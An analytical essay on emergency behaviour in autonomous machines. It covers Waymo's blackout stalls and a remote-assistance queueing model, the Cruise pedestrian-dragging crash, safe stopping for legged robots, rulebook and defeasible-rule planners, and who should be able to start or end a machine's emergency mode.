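Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At a hearing in March 2026, San Francisco officials gave less flattering figures. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that they cited nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer, a number from Waymo's own data. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. (SFCTA describes the long stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. A count of stops is more plausible, since one car can stop several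 times and Waymo had only about 3,000 cars in the whole country.)

If every long stop happened at a dark signal, and none of those cars is counted among the 7,000 crossings, then about one attempt in five went wrong. The true share may be lower, because some cars probably stopped behind other traffic. Most attempts succeeded, so the four-way-stop rule seems sound, and the problem was what the cars did when they were unsure.

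The long stops add up to at least 50 hours, and probably far more, but Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had blocked traffic. SFCTA reports that one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city also struggled to reach Waymo. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. Fast Company's investigation of city records, as summarised by GSMinfo, found that dispatchers rang Waymo 31 times and spent almost three hours on the line. Dispatchers were also handling a 40% rise in emergency calls from the public that day.

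### How a sensible precaution became a queue

Asking an operator was reasonable for a single car, because a check that is answered within seconds causes very little delay and may prevent a crash. But the harm from waiting depends on how many other cars are asking, and no car's software took that into account.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how sharply the consequences of stopping can change. A fleet has 1,000 cars and ten operators. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, and an operator needs one minute to answer. On average, fewer than two operators are busy, and a car finds all ten occupied about once in 100,000 requests, so ten operators seem like more than enough.

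Then the lights go out, and requests rise to 15 a minute. The operators can answer only ten, so at first the queue grows by five cars a minute. A waiting car makes no new requests, which slows the growth, and the queue levels off when

$$15\left(1-\frac{n}{1000}\right)=10,$$

where $n$ is the number of cars waiting. This gives $n\approx333$. A third of the fleet is now stationary, and each car waits about 33 minutes for an answer that takes one minute to give.

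There would have been no lasting queue with 16 operators, or if the cars had sent requests a little over a third less often. A fleet like this can handle several small outages and then stall in one that is only somewhat larger, so success in the small ones was weak evidence that the system would handle a larger one.

The ordinary-day calculation assumed that cars need help independently of one another, but a blackout can make many cars need help at once. Treating a policy and its safeguard as independent is the same mistake when glare can make both fail. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the outage also disrupted the mobile phone networks that carry the requests, so remote help was harder to get.

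Fortune reported that Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed this on operational management rather than the cars' software. That seems only half right. Waymo could have had more operators ready, but the software also had no good way to proceed when operators didn't respond for a long time.

### Designing for a whole fleet

Waymo's main remedy is to notify the whole fleet of a regional outage. Wang quotes the company's director of product management, who says that Waymo can now do this, so cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the model, this brings the request rate back below ten a minute and the queue disappears. The notice also takes into account that hundreds of requests concerned the same outage, which the individual checks did not.

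However, a shared answer can be wrong for many cars at once. According to Waymo's account, police had to direct traffic at some intersections during the blackout. A car shouldn't treat a dark signal as a four-way stop when an officer is directing traffic, so it still has to detect the officer even if it has just received an instruction to proceed more decisively.

The cars also need a rule for when nobody answers, because waiting indefinitely in a live traffic lane is often a poor choice. A car might wait 60 seconds, then look for a place to pull over, and cross as it would at a four-way stop only if its sensors have a clear view. The right limit depends on where the car has stopped, since a ten-minute wait that may be harmless in a parking bay could be deadly outside a fire station.

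Operators should not simply answer requests in the order they arrive. Stanford CIS, a research centre, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. If car A is stuck behind car B, which is stuck behind car C, answering A's request achieves nothing until C has moved. Operators who treat each car as independent will miss this. Waymo told the hearing that it had since created a kind of triage for operational problems, but it would not disclose how many operators it had for each car on the road.

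Even ending the service takes planning. During the blackout, the city's mayor asked Waymo to get its cars off the road. The company paused the service and directed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Ordering every car to stop immediately would have made things worse.

Later events suggest that the blackout wasn't an isolated case. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* reports that some ran out of power and had to be towed. A stopped car still uses electricity for its computers and sensors, so a stop that is safe for ten minutes may become unsafe if it lasts three hours.

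Care robots could overwhelm an emergency service in a similar way, even though a mistaken ambulance call from one robot seems almost harmless. Suppose an earthquake hits a city with 10,000 of these robots and sets off the fall detectors in a fifth of their flats. If each of those robots calls an ambulance, dispatchers who can take 20 calls a minute will need 100 minutes to answer all 2,000, and a woman who really has fallen might be last in the queue. A manufacturer could have the robots ask their owners first, or send the dispatchers a single ranked list, but it has to build that in before the earthquake.

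### A car that should have stayed put

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off to pull over with the woman underneath and, according to Fortune (2024), dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres).

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the accident for Cruise, found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as an impact on the side of the car. The car therefore responded by pulling out of the traffic, which is usually sensible after a minor side impact. Cruise recalled its cars the following month to change how they responded after a crash.

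Pulling over also addresses a complaint. Two months before the accident, *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides from City & County of San Francisco officials, described unexpected stops by Cruise cars that lasted from minutes to hours. A designer who had heard only that complaint might conclude that a car should always clear the lane, while one who had heard only about the dragging might conclude that it should never move after a collision, but neither rule is safe in every situation.

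The emergency response here is to stay still, and the car should do so when $p$, the probability that someone is underneath it, exceeds the trigger threshold, $C/(B+C)$. If $B$ is 1,000 and $C$, the cost of blocking a quiet street for a few minutes, is 1, the threshold is about 0.1%. An ambulance waiting behind the car might raise $C$ to 50 and the threshold to nearly 5%. Just after a car has hit a pedestrian it can no longer see, $p$ is far above both thresholds, while at a dark signal with no collision it is practically zero.

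The table sets out the safest response in some of the scenes that robotaxis have met, with a plausible response that would do harm.

| Scene | Safest response | Harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic signal | stop, then take turns | wait in the intersection |
| Person under the car | stay still | pull over |
| Ambulance behind | move aside | stop in the lane |
| Flooded road ahead | stop short and find another way | drive into the water |
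| Closed freeway lane ahead | merge into an open lane | drive between the cones |

An emergency mode for a car therefore needs several manoeuvres and a way to choose between them. Cruise's car had more than one response available and chose the wrong one. The need to choose conflicts with the advice to keep a backup controller simple, because the car must first recognise the scene, which is one of the hardest things it does, and the perception system may be the part that has failed.

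One compromise is to base the most important choices on facts that are easy to sense. A car can detect contact without identifying what it touched. A rule such as "after any contact near a person, don't move until someone has checked underneath" needs no judgement about which side took the impact. It will sometimes block a road needlessly, but that is much less harmful than what it prevents. Because the rule applies only after contact, it doesn't hold cars at dark traffic signals, where it would be a bad rule.

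A self-driving car can handle a flood badly by driving into the water or by stopping where it blocks traffic. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that a Waymo car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, after which the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and updated their software. In November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service there after its cars blocked intersections, apparently because they stopped rather than drive through the water. It is unclear whether the update made the cars more likely to stop. But if a car has only one threshold for stopping at water, any change that keeps it out of floods will tend to make it block traffic more often. Measuring the depth more accurately would help with both problems, as would routing cars around flooded streets.

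### What the crash record adds

Robotaxis may still be much safer than human drivers overall. Waymo told KQED that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, gives more recent company claims of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries. These are Waymo's own comparisons, and they depend on which human drivers and roads it chooses as the benchmark. But a benchmark fairly favourable to Waymo would not fully account for reductions this large.

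Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found part of the same pattern in federal data, with Waymo's crash rate per million miles falling. The number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year, but the company had put many more cars on the road. A falling rate doesn't by itself show that the cars are safer than people.

This evidence is mostly about the default policy. A car that delays an ambulance by 40 minutes without touching it adds nothing to the crash count, even if the patient dies, and one bad evening hardly changes an average over a year of ordinary trips. A fleet can therefore be very good at avoiding collisions and very bad in a blackout. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, banning robotaxis because of the stalls could leave more people injured, so the case for fixing the emergency mode is stronger than the case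 for a ban.

### Regulators in 2026

American regulators moved in that direction during 2026.

| Date | Body | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | California DMV | adopted rules that let it impose targeted restrictions on a driverless fleet and let police cite companies for traffic violations |
| 1 July | State of California | deadline for companies to run a phone line that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds |
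| 8 July | NHTSA | told developers to propose fixes for interference with first responders by the end of the month |
| 11 November | California DMV | barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that NHTSA's letter rejected the idea that these incidents are rare. The agency described a "clear pattern" of cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire trucks, and failing to respond properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. It named no companies and set no specific penalties, but said it could hold companies to standards like those for human drivers who obstruct emergency crews.

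California's 30-second rule for answering calls comes from a 2024 law, AB 1777. The dispatcher's 53-minute wait during the blackout was more than 100 times as long. The rule is worth having, but a quick answer may not get the car moved. KQED quotes a deputy fire chief who said that remote operators sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle, so his crews have to. A company could also meet the limit on ordinary days and miss it during the next blackout, so a regulator should test the line with a simulated surge of calls. The law also requires the cars to respect electronic boundaries around emergency scenes, which could keep them from arriving at all.

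The freeway ban concerned cars that failed to stop or hold back. Potter reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November 2026, and that another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280 the next day. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* says that the DMV acted because similar incidents had occurred in May and Waymo's corrections had not prevented new ones. The ban lasts until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Waymo has also withdrawn from freeways in other states while it evaluates its cars' performance, but it still operates on ordinary streets.

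Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports the explanation for the earlier incidents that the company gave in its recall filing. The cars could enter construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", because they failed to recognise the zone, or both. A car that avoids one hazard by swerving into a lane full of workers has too narrow a protective goal, much like the health manager that left the lunar rover short of power.

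Together, the blackout and the freeway incidents give little support for a general instruction to be more cautious or bolder. Companies have a reason to make their cars keep driving in uncertain situations if regulators punish only stalling, and to let them freeze if regulators punish only incursions. NHTSA avoids creating either incentive by naming both faults in its letter.

In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A 2025 state law requires companies to get state authorisation before they run cars without a human driver, and to prepare a plan for how first responders should deal with the cars. Cities have little power of their own, and GSMinfo reports that Austin officials can only pass residents' complaints to the companies.

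### Robots that fall when they stop

Cutting the power to a two-legged robot can make it fall on someone, because it has to keep adjusting its balance even to stand still. A wheeled robot usually stays upright when it loses power.

It can't halt instantly while walking either. In a common simplified model, the robot is a single mass at height $h$ on a weightless leg. If it is moving at speed $v$, it can come to rest by placing its foot a distance

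$$d=v\sqrt{h/g}$$

ahead of its centre of mass, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. Engineers call this spot the *capture point*. For a robot walking at 1 metre per second with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, $d$ is about 30 centimetres. So stopping requires at least one more well-placed step.

Delay makes that step longer. While the robot tips forward over its standing foot, the distance from that foot to the capture point grows in proportion to $e^{t/\sqrt{h/g}}$. If the robot's mass is directly above the foot when the trigger fires, and the backup takes a fifth of a second to react, the distance grows from 30 to about 59 centimetres. A small robot may be unable to step that far. If the woman is lying where the foot has to land, the robot cannot stop safely, and the backup would have had to act earlier.

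The fall itself could seriously injure someone lying next to the robot. A rigid pole 1.6 metres tall with a mass of 60 kilograms, toppling from a lean of five degrees, would hit the floor after about 1.2 seconds, with its top moving at about 7 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour). This is only a rough estimate for the robot's head, because a real robot with limp knees would crumple and land differently.

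ISO allows two kinds of emergency stop, an immediate power cut and a controlled halt, and the controlled halt suits legged robots better. Boston Dynamics' software for Spot, its four-legged robot, can either cut motor power at once or have the robot sit down first. Sitting down is much safer for anyone nearby, but it requires working motors, sensors and balance software, and someone may press the button because one of these has failed. A designer therefore needs both stops, and a rule for when the robot should stop trying to sit and cut the power.

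In a factory, a fence or a marked zone can keep people out of reach of a falling robot. A zone for the robot described above would have to extend at least 1.6 metres in every direction, which is wider than many hallways.

Safety standards have been slow to deal with this. Traditional rules for industrial robots treat removing power as a reliable way to make a machine safe. In 2025 an ISO group was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they stay upright only while their controllers are working. That standard would not directly cover a robot that helps a frail woman at home. ISO's standard for personal care robots covers robots in homes, but its first edition dates from 2014, before companies began offering humanoids for household work. For the laundry robot, a low, heavy base on wheels avoids most of the problem,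 provided the flat has no stairs.

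## Which rules may be broken in an emergency

Sometimes the safest action is one that a machine's ordinary rules forbid. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo car that faced this conflict when a scooter rider fell out of the bike lane in front of it. The car swerved left and nearly crossed into oncoming traffic. A car can do this without an emergency mode if its rules are ranked by importance, with avoiding a person above staying in lane.

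A permissive emergency mode is useful when the order of priorities has to change. On an ordinary day, the care robot should put the woman's privacy above checking on her quickly, so it knocks and waits outside the bathroom. If she has just cried out and gone silent, checking on her quickly should come first.

### Ranking the rules

A *rulebook* is a formal way to rank rules. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines a rule as a function $r$ that measures how badly a course of events $x$ violates it, with 0 for no violation. Some rules rank above others. Then $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, for every rule $r$,

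$$r(x)>r(y)\ \Rightarrow\ r'(x)<r'(y)\ \text{ for some } r' \text{ ranked above } r.$$

Violating one rule more severely is acceptable only if it reduces the violation of a more important rule. Swerving around the scooter rider passes this test. Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which made the ride more comfortable. Although this manoeuvre was much like the swerve, it fails the test in any rulebook that ranks keeping to the correct side of the road above comfort.

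*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a rulebook can also rank two rules equally or leave them unranked against each other. Adding up weighted penalties in effect gives every rule the same rank, so enough small gains can outweigh a serious violation.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) accept this weakness in exchange for speed in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their driving controller sorts rules into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency), squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight that is far larger for the higher tiers. For example, if the weights were 1,000 for safety and 1 for comfort, cutting a safety margin by 0.1 would add a penalty of $1000\times0.1^2=10$, while exceeding a comfort limit by 4 would add $4^2=16$,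 so the controller would cut the safety margin if it had to choose between them. A strict ranking would never allow that, but enforcing one would mean solving several optimisation problems in every control cycle.

Some rule violations that look like emergencies are caused by a failure to plan ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. If the planner doesn't look far enough ahead, the car can't get back into its lane before the sign, so it has to break the rule. The remedy is to make the planner look further ahead, since an exemption from the rule would only hide the fault.

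### Exceptions and violations

A *strict rule* applies whenever its conditions hold. A *defeasible rule* applies normally but admits exceptions. Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, illustrate the second kind with a robot in a burning building:

1. Normally, the robot must not enter a room where there is a fire.
2. Normally, this prohibition lapses if the robot is wearing protective equipment.
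3. Rule 2 overrides rule 1.

A robot that goes in with the equipment on breaks no rule, because an *exception* covers it. If it goes in without the equipment, the prohibition still applies and it commits a *violation*. There may be good reasons for going in either way, but only the violation has to be accounted for afterwards.

In *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, Tummala and Inclezan (2025) call a rule "strict" if it has no exceptions. Their agent can still violate both strict and defeasible rules, and it incurs a penalty either way.

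The term "rule breaking" can also blur the difference. *Immune Moral Models?* (2021) argues for "pro-social rule breaking" and suggests that an eldercare agent might break a privacy rule if the person hasn't moved for ten minutes. But if a designer writes that condition in advance, it works as an exception to the rule. The robot doesn't need to weigh privacy against safety, because the designer has already done so.

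### Putting time before penalties

Tummala and Inclezan tested their approach on a simulated car in a small town with 14 locations. The car gets penalty points each time it breaks a rule. In ordinary mode, it picks the plan with the fewest points and uses travel time to break ties. In emergency mode, it picks the fastest plan and uses points to break ties. The rules and penalties are the same in both modes.

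In one example, the car has to get from location 6 to location 10. The ordinary plan takes 67 time units and incurs no points. It follows every speed limit and waits for a stopped school bus. The emergency plan takes 30 units and incurs 15 points: 3 for entering a no-entry road, and 3 for speeding on each of its four stretches of road. On the last stretch, the car drives at 85 miles per hour where the limit is 25.

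Some sensible plans fall between these two. The table applies Tummala and Inclezan's timings and penalties to the emergency route. In each row, the car slows to the speed limit on one more stretch than in the row above.

| Plan | Time units | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 30 | 15 |
| Obeys the limit on the 45 mph road | 35 | 12 |
| Also on the first 15 mph road | 40 | 9 |
| Also on the second 15 mph road | 45 | 6 |
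| Also on the last road (25 mph) | 55 | 3 |
| Ordinary plan, by another route | 67 | 0 |

The emergency mode always picks the top row, even if arriving within 45 units would be soon enough for the passenger. It would incur any number of extra points to save one unit of time. Tummala and Inclezan mention another mode, which sets a maximum time and looks for the plan with the fewest points within that limit. With a limit of 45 units, the car would incur at most 6 points instead of 15. This seems a better design for most emergencies, although somebody has to supply the limit, and nobody knows what it should be for a woman lying unconscious.

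### Why a bigger penalty doesn't protect pedestrians

Tummala and Inclezan at first gave failing to stop for pedestrians a penalty of 3 points, the same as for speeding by 20 miles per hour. Raising that penalty would make the ordinary mode safer but have almost no effect in emergency mode, which puts speed first and compares points only between plans that take equally long. Stopping takes 2 time units, so the car would drive on however high the penalty was.

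They therefore add an absolute bar. Violations that could hurt people get a high penalty, such as 50 points, and the planner rejects any plan that contains one. In emergency mode, the number then serves only as a label. With the bar in place, their driving rules fall into these groups:

| Rule | Kind | May the car break it in an emergency? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep near the speed limit | defeasible | yes |
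| Don't enter a no-entry road | strict | yes |
| Don't roll through a stop sign | strict | yes |
| Don't cross on a red light | strict | yes |
| Stop for people crossing | strict | no |
| Don't move while a school bus is stopped | strict | no |

Their Scenario 5 shows the effect of the bar. The car has to drive from location 6 through location 5 to location 4, and people are crossing at location 5. The emergency agent stops for them. An earlier planner by Harders and Inclezan had a "Risky" mode that ignored all rules and minimized the number of steps, and it drives on without stopping. The emergency plan is still faster, at 17 units to the Risky plan's 20 by Tummala and Inclezan's timings, because speed isn't a factor in the Risky mode's planning and the car drives the last stretch at 15 miles per hour.

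However, the emergency agent approaches the people crossing at 85 miles per hour in a 25 mile-per-hour zone. The simulated car can stop at the next location from any speed, but a real car braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, would need about 100 metres to stop from 85 miles per hour, compared with about 9 metres from 25. The rule forbids failing to stop for pedestrians but not driving towards them too fast to stop, so on a real street this plan could kill someone without breaking the rule.

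The prohibition also does not cover red lights or no-entry roads, where other drivers could be hurt. This omission is harmless in the simulation, which has no other cars, but it would be serious anywhere else.

A ban on putting people at risk can also leave the agent with no plan, if every way of reaching the goal would break it. Tummala and Inclezan suggest that the agent's controllers could then replace the ban with an instruction to minimise such violations before considering anything else. The agent would then find a plan whenever the goal is reachable, but that plan may endanger one person to help another. A care robot that finds no permissible plan should probably give up on the goal and call for help.

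### How long the planning takes

In the three hardest driving scenarios, Tummala and Inclezan's emergency mode took between 12.6 and 18.2 seconds to produce a plan on an ordinary computer. A car travelling at 45 miles per hour would cover roughly 250 to 370 metres in that time. An improved version, which skips rules about actions that are physically impossible at the time, cut planning to between 4.5 and 6 seconds, during which the car would cover about 90 to 120 metres.

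Choosing speeds takes up much of the planning time. The car could choose from eleven speeds in the three hardest scenarios and from six in the easier ones. When Tummala and Inclezan raised the number from six to eight in one of the easier scenarios, the emergency planning time rose from 5.5 to 13.6 seconds. A real city has far more than 14 locations, so this kind of planning is much too slow to decide whether to swerve, though it could be fast enough to choose a route to a hospital.

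Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller plans only three seconds ahead and updates its plan ten times a second. The median update took 28 milliseconds to compute and the slowest took 104, slightly more than the 100 available. Hajieghrary and colleagues don't claim that the controller always meets this deadline or that it is formally safe. The two approaches could work together, with a slow planner deciding which rules the trip may break and a fast controller handling the next few seconds.

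Planning is much easier indoors. In a simulated building with nine rooms, locked doors and occasional fires, Tummala and Inclezan's planner took less than half a second in every scenario. A care robot could even plan in advance. In a six-room flat, there are only 36 combinations of the robot's location and the room where a fire starts, so at half a second each, the robot could compute a plan for all of them in 18 seconds. Blocked doors and the woman's position would multiply the number of cases, but the robot could work through them overnight.

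### Changing the rules partway through a task

A robot is usually already doing another task when an emergency begins. Glaze and Inclezan (2025), in *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, simulated a mining robot whose human controller can change its mode during a task. The robot has to collect gold, silver and iron, in that order by rule, from a grid of nine locations.

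| Mode | Where it may go | Obeys the order rule | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | low-risk locations | yes | 14 |
| Normal | low- and medium-risk locations | yes | 12 |
| Risky | anywhere | no | 7 |

When the controller switches the robot from Safe to Normal mode after three steps and to Risky mode after seven, the robot finishes in 10 steps. This is faster than staying in Safe mode but slower than using Risky mode from the start, because the robot follows stricter rules at first.

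Each time its mode changes, the robot makes a new plan from where it is. It judges its earlier actions by the mode in force at the time. Otherwise, a robot returning to Safe mode after an emergency might already have broken that mode's rules, and no new plan could satisfy them. The robot also has subgoals, so it can collect what its current mode allows and then wait. In one scenario, the silver is in a medium-risk location, so the robot in Safe mode collects the gold and then waits indefinitely unless someone changes its mode.

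Each switch requires another round of planning. In the simulated building, one round took about 7 to 10 seconds, and a task with one switch took about 13 to 16 seconds. An emergency mode that starts with a round of planning therefore needs a simple holding action for the meantime, such as stopping or backing away from the fire.

### A driver that infers the emergency

*Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a driver whose priorities change without anyone selecting a mode. Active inference is a theory in which an agent estimates the hidden causes of what it observes, then chooses actions that it expects to reduce uncertainty and lead to the observations it prefers.

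A simulated car is in the left lane and may have to move right to let an emergency vehicle pass. If the line between the lanes is solid, crossing it makes other drivers honk, which the agent strongly prefers to avoid. The agent normally has a mild preference for the right lane, and a much stronger one in an emergency. When the line is solid, it therefore stays in its lane unless there is a siren, in which case it crosses despite the honking. If there is no siren and the line becomes dashed later, it waits until then to move right.

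The agent starts with a 12.5% belief that there is an emergency. It expects to hear a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise, so a siren is seven times as likely in an emergency. By Bayes' rule, hearing it once raises the probability to 50%, and hearing it again raises it to 87.5%, provided that the two observations are independent and the situation hasn't changed. (A siren on the car radio would have the same effect.)

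Constant and colleagues' design has no separate emergency controller, but it still has modes. Their model includes a hidden state with two values, "normal" and "emergency", each with its own preferences. No person sets the mode, so priorities can change without waiting for anyone, but the change is harder to check. Glaze and Inclezan's robot has a record of which mode applied at each step, whereas an investigator who wanted to know why Constant and colleagues' driver crossed the line would have to reconstruct what it believed at that moment.

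Constant and colleagues also consider crossing the line lawful, because the duty to let an emergency vehicle pass overrides the duty to stay in lane. On that view, the driver is using a legal exception, and the honking is only a social penalty. So the simulation is better evidence that an agent can learn from context which of two legal duties applies than that it can judge when to break the law.

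The model is small and built for one task. Constant and colleagues chose its numbers to illustrate the idea, and the agent doesn't learn from experience. The agent also doesn't represent collisions, so it can't check whether the right lane is clear before moving into it. A real car would need a prohibition like Tummala and Inclezan's as well as the preferences.

### Who sets the penalties

All of these designs depend on numbers or rankings that somebody has to choose. Tummala and Inclezan leave the penalties to experts in ethics and traffic regulation and offer their three-point scale only as an illustration. Even so, the scale shows how easily such choices go wrong:

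- Rolling through two stop signs costs 4 points and running one red light costs 3, so the ordinary mode would rather run the red light.
- The car pays for speeding once per stretch of road. If a mapmaker divides a road in two, the penalty for speeding along it doubles.
- In a 25 zone, driving at 65 or at 85 miles per hour costs the same 3 points and takes the same 5 time units. The car has no reason to choose 65, although at 85 it carries about 71% more energy into a crash.

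These errors matter most in ordinary mode, where points come first. In emergency mode, points only break ties, so the main decision is which violations to bar altogether. Experts would do better to spend their time on that than on whether running a stop sign should count for 2 points or 3. It is also an easier question to put to the public, since most people have a view on whether a robot may ever drive through a crosswalk with people on it, but not on how many points that should count for.

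### Cases that nobody foresaw

A ranking can handle new combinations of familiar rules. The Waymo car's designers didn't need to foresee a falling scooter rider as long as they had ranked avoiding people above staying in the lane. But a ranking can't account for a danger that no rule describes. Suppose the care robot ranks getting the woman out above keeping doors closed, and the quickest way out is through the kitchen door. Opening the door may feed the fire with air and fill the hallway with smoke. If no rule covers smoke, opening the door will still rank highest, and the robot won't be able to tell from its calculation that a danger has been left out.

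A ranking may also fail to say which of two rules takes priority. Tummala and Inclezan assume that the rules give exactly one answer in every situation, and regard an ambiguous set of rules as badly written. That is reasonable for a town with 11 rules, but the designer of a home robot may have written "normally, don't take hold of her without her consent" and "normally, move people away from a fire" without saying which overrides the other. Software tools can find some of these conflicts in advance. When the robot meets one they missed, it has good reason to ask a person if there is time, and otherwise to choose the action that is easiest to undo.

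### A list of exceptions or a general licence

A designer can list specific exceptions or give the robot a general licence to ignore its rules. Inclezan and colleagues include such a licence as a "non-conforming" mode, which looks only for the shortest plan. They suggest that this mode may be preferable when a life is at stake and obeying the rules could make the rescue too late.

Their own results suggest that a licence to break rules often gains little. They report five scenarios in the simulated building, chosen to bring out the differences between modes. The non-conforming mode saved steps in only two of them, compared with a "pragmatic" mode that breaks no rules and otherwise takes the shortest route. It cut the plan from six steps to five in one scenario and from seven to two in the other. The second saving could matter a great deal in a fire, but a designer could probably get most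 of it by finding the rule that caused the detour and writing an exception to it.

The opposite extreme, allowing only what the rules expressly permit, doesn't work either. Inclezan and colleagues' "paranoid" mode does this, and it found no plan in any of the driving scenarios, because traffic rules mostly state what drivers may not do. A list for emergencies should therefore name the prohibitions to lift and leave everything else unchanged.

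False alarms strengthen the case for a list. The fall detector described earlier produces about ten false alarms for every real emergency. Suppose that breaking the right rule averts 50 units of harm in each of 100 real emergencies, and that a list covers 80 of them while a licence covers all 100. The licence then averts 1,000 more units of harm. But it also applies during 1,000 false alarms, so it is worse overall if it adds more than one unit of harm per false alarm on average, and unlocking the front door needlessly was assumed to do 20 units.

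The comparison would favour a licence if the list covered very few emergencies or if false alarms were rare. A care robot that spends years in one flat meets neither condition, but a rescue robot that firefighters send into a burning building might meet both, since somebody has already confirmed the emergency and events inside are hard to predict.

For the kitchen fire, the designer could go through the three prohibitions from the start one at a time:

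| Ordinary rule | Exception in a fire |
|---|---|
| Don't unlock the front door | the smoke alarm is sounding and a second sensor detects smoke or heat |
| Don't take hold of her without her consent | smoke is reaching her and she doesn't respond |
| Don't enter the kitchen while the stove is on | none |

The robot would be barred at all times from any action likely to injure her, so even under the second exception it may not drag her down a flight of stairs. If something happens that the list doesn't cover, the robot follows its ordinary rules and calls the fire service, which they don't forbid.

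## Who may start and end the emergency mode

An exception that lets the care robot unlock the front door during a fire also helps a burglar who can convince the robot that there is a fire. So a designer has to decide who can start the emergency mode and who can end it, as well as what it permits.

The authority to start and end the emergency mode could belong to the machine itself or to its operator, meaning the person it normally works for or under (here the woman or her daughter). It could also belong to a bystander or first responder on the scene, or to a remote team employed by the manufacturer.

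| Holder | What they can see | How fast they can act | How someone could abuse the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | its sensor readings | under a second | fool a sensor |
| Operator | the surroundings and what is normal there | seconds, or never if she is unconscious | claim an emergency in order to spy on a relative |
| Bystander or first responder | the scene at close range, but not the machine's plans | seconds after arriving | fake an emergency or pose as a firefighter |
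| Remote team | camera images and data from many machines | seconds to hours, depending on the queue | take over thousands of machines at once |

A bystander can see a woman under a car when the car's software can't detect her. A remote team can see that the same power cut has stopped hundreds of cars, though in the Waymo blackout the team couldn't answer all the cars' requests.

Some holders can also have switches that stop more than others do. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company Salesforce that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's whole account. It works by blocking the credentials the agent needs. The switch for the whole account is the most useful in a disaster, but it would also do the most damage if misused, so fewer people should hold it.

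Many people should be able to reduce what the machine can do, but few should be able to increase it, so the right to start a mode need not include the right to end it. Almost anyone should be able to start a restrictive mode, because a false trigger usually does little harm. Ending it sets the machine moving again, so that should fall to someone who has checked that it is safe. A permissive mode gives the machine new powers, so only a few people should be able to start one, though many may end it.

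Even so, taking powers away needs some care. If the robot is moving the woman away from the smoke and a neighbour shouts "stop", it should put her down safely rather than let go of her, and then do nothing more without permission.

### Break-glass access

Hospitals have a similar problem with medical records. A doctor may urgently need the record of an unconscious patient who isn't normally in her care, and asking for permission could take too long. *Break-glass* access, named after the glass that people break to reach a fire alarm, lets any qualified person claim wider powers in an emergency. The system grants them at once, withdraws them after a set time, and logs who used them and for what, so that somebody can review the log afterwards. Computer administrators use the same idea when they keep a sealed emergency account in case the ordinary login system fails.

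Break-glass access moves the check from before the action to after it, so it relies on deterrence. Suppose an employee would gain 1 unit from looking at a neighbour's record and lose 100 if a reviewer caught him. He has no reason to look if the chance of getting caught is above 1%. But a burglar who gives a false name loses nothing in the review, however thorough it is, so the method suits people the system can identify.

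Review also works only when there are few enough cases to examine. If a ward's staff use break-glass access 50 times a day because their ordinary permissions are too narrow, nobody will read the log properly, and a nosy employee's search will look like all the others. The remedy is to widen the ordinary permissions.

*A Fault-Tolerant Emergency-Aware Access Control Scheme for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2012) describes a related design, with a hospital as the case study, in which the system starts the emergency access itself. It detects an emergency, selects suitable people, gives them an "emergency role" and notifies them without waiting for a request. Each permission has a time limit, one component records every action, and the system evaluates the response afterwards so that it can choose better next time.

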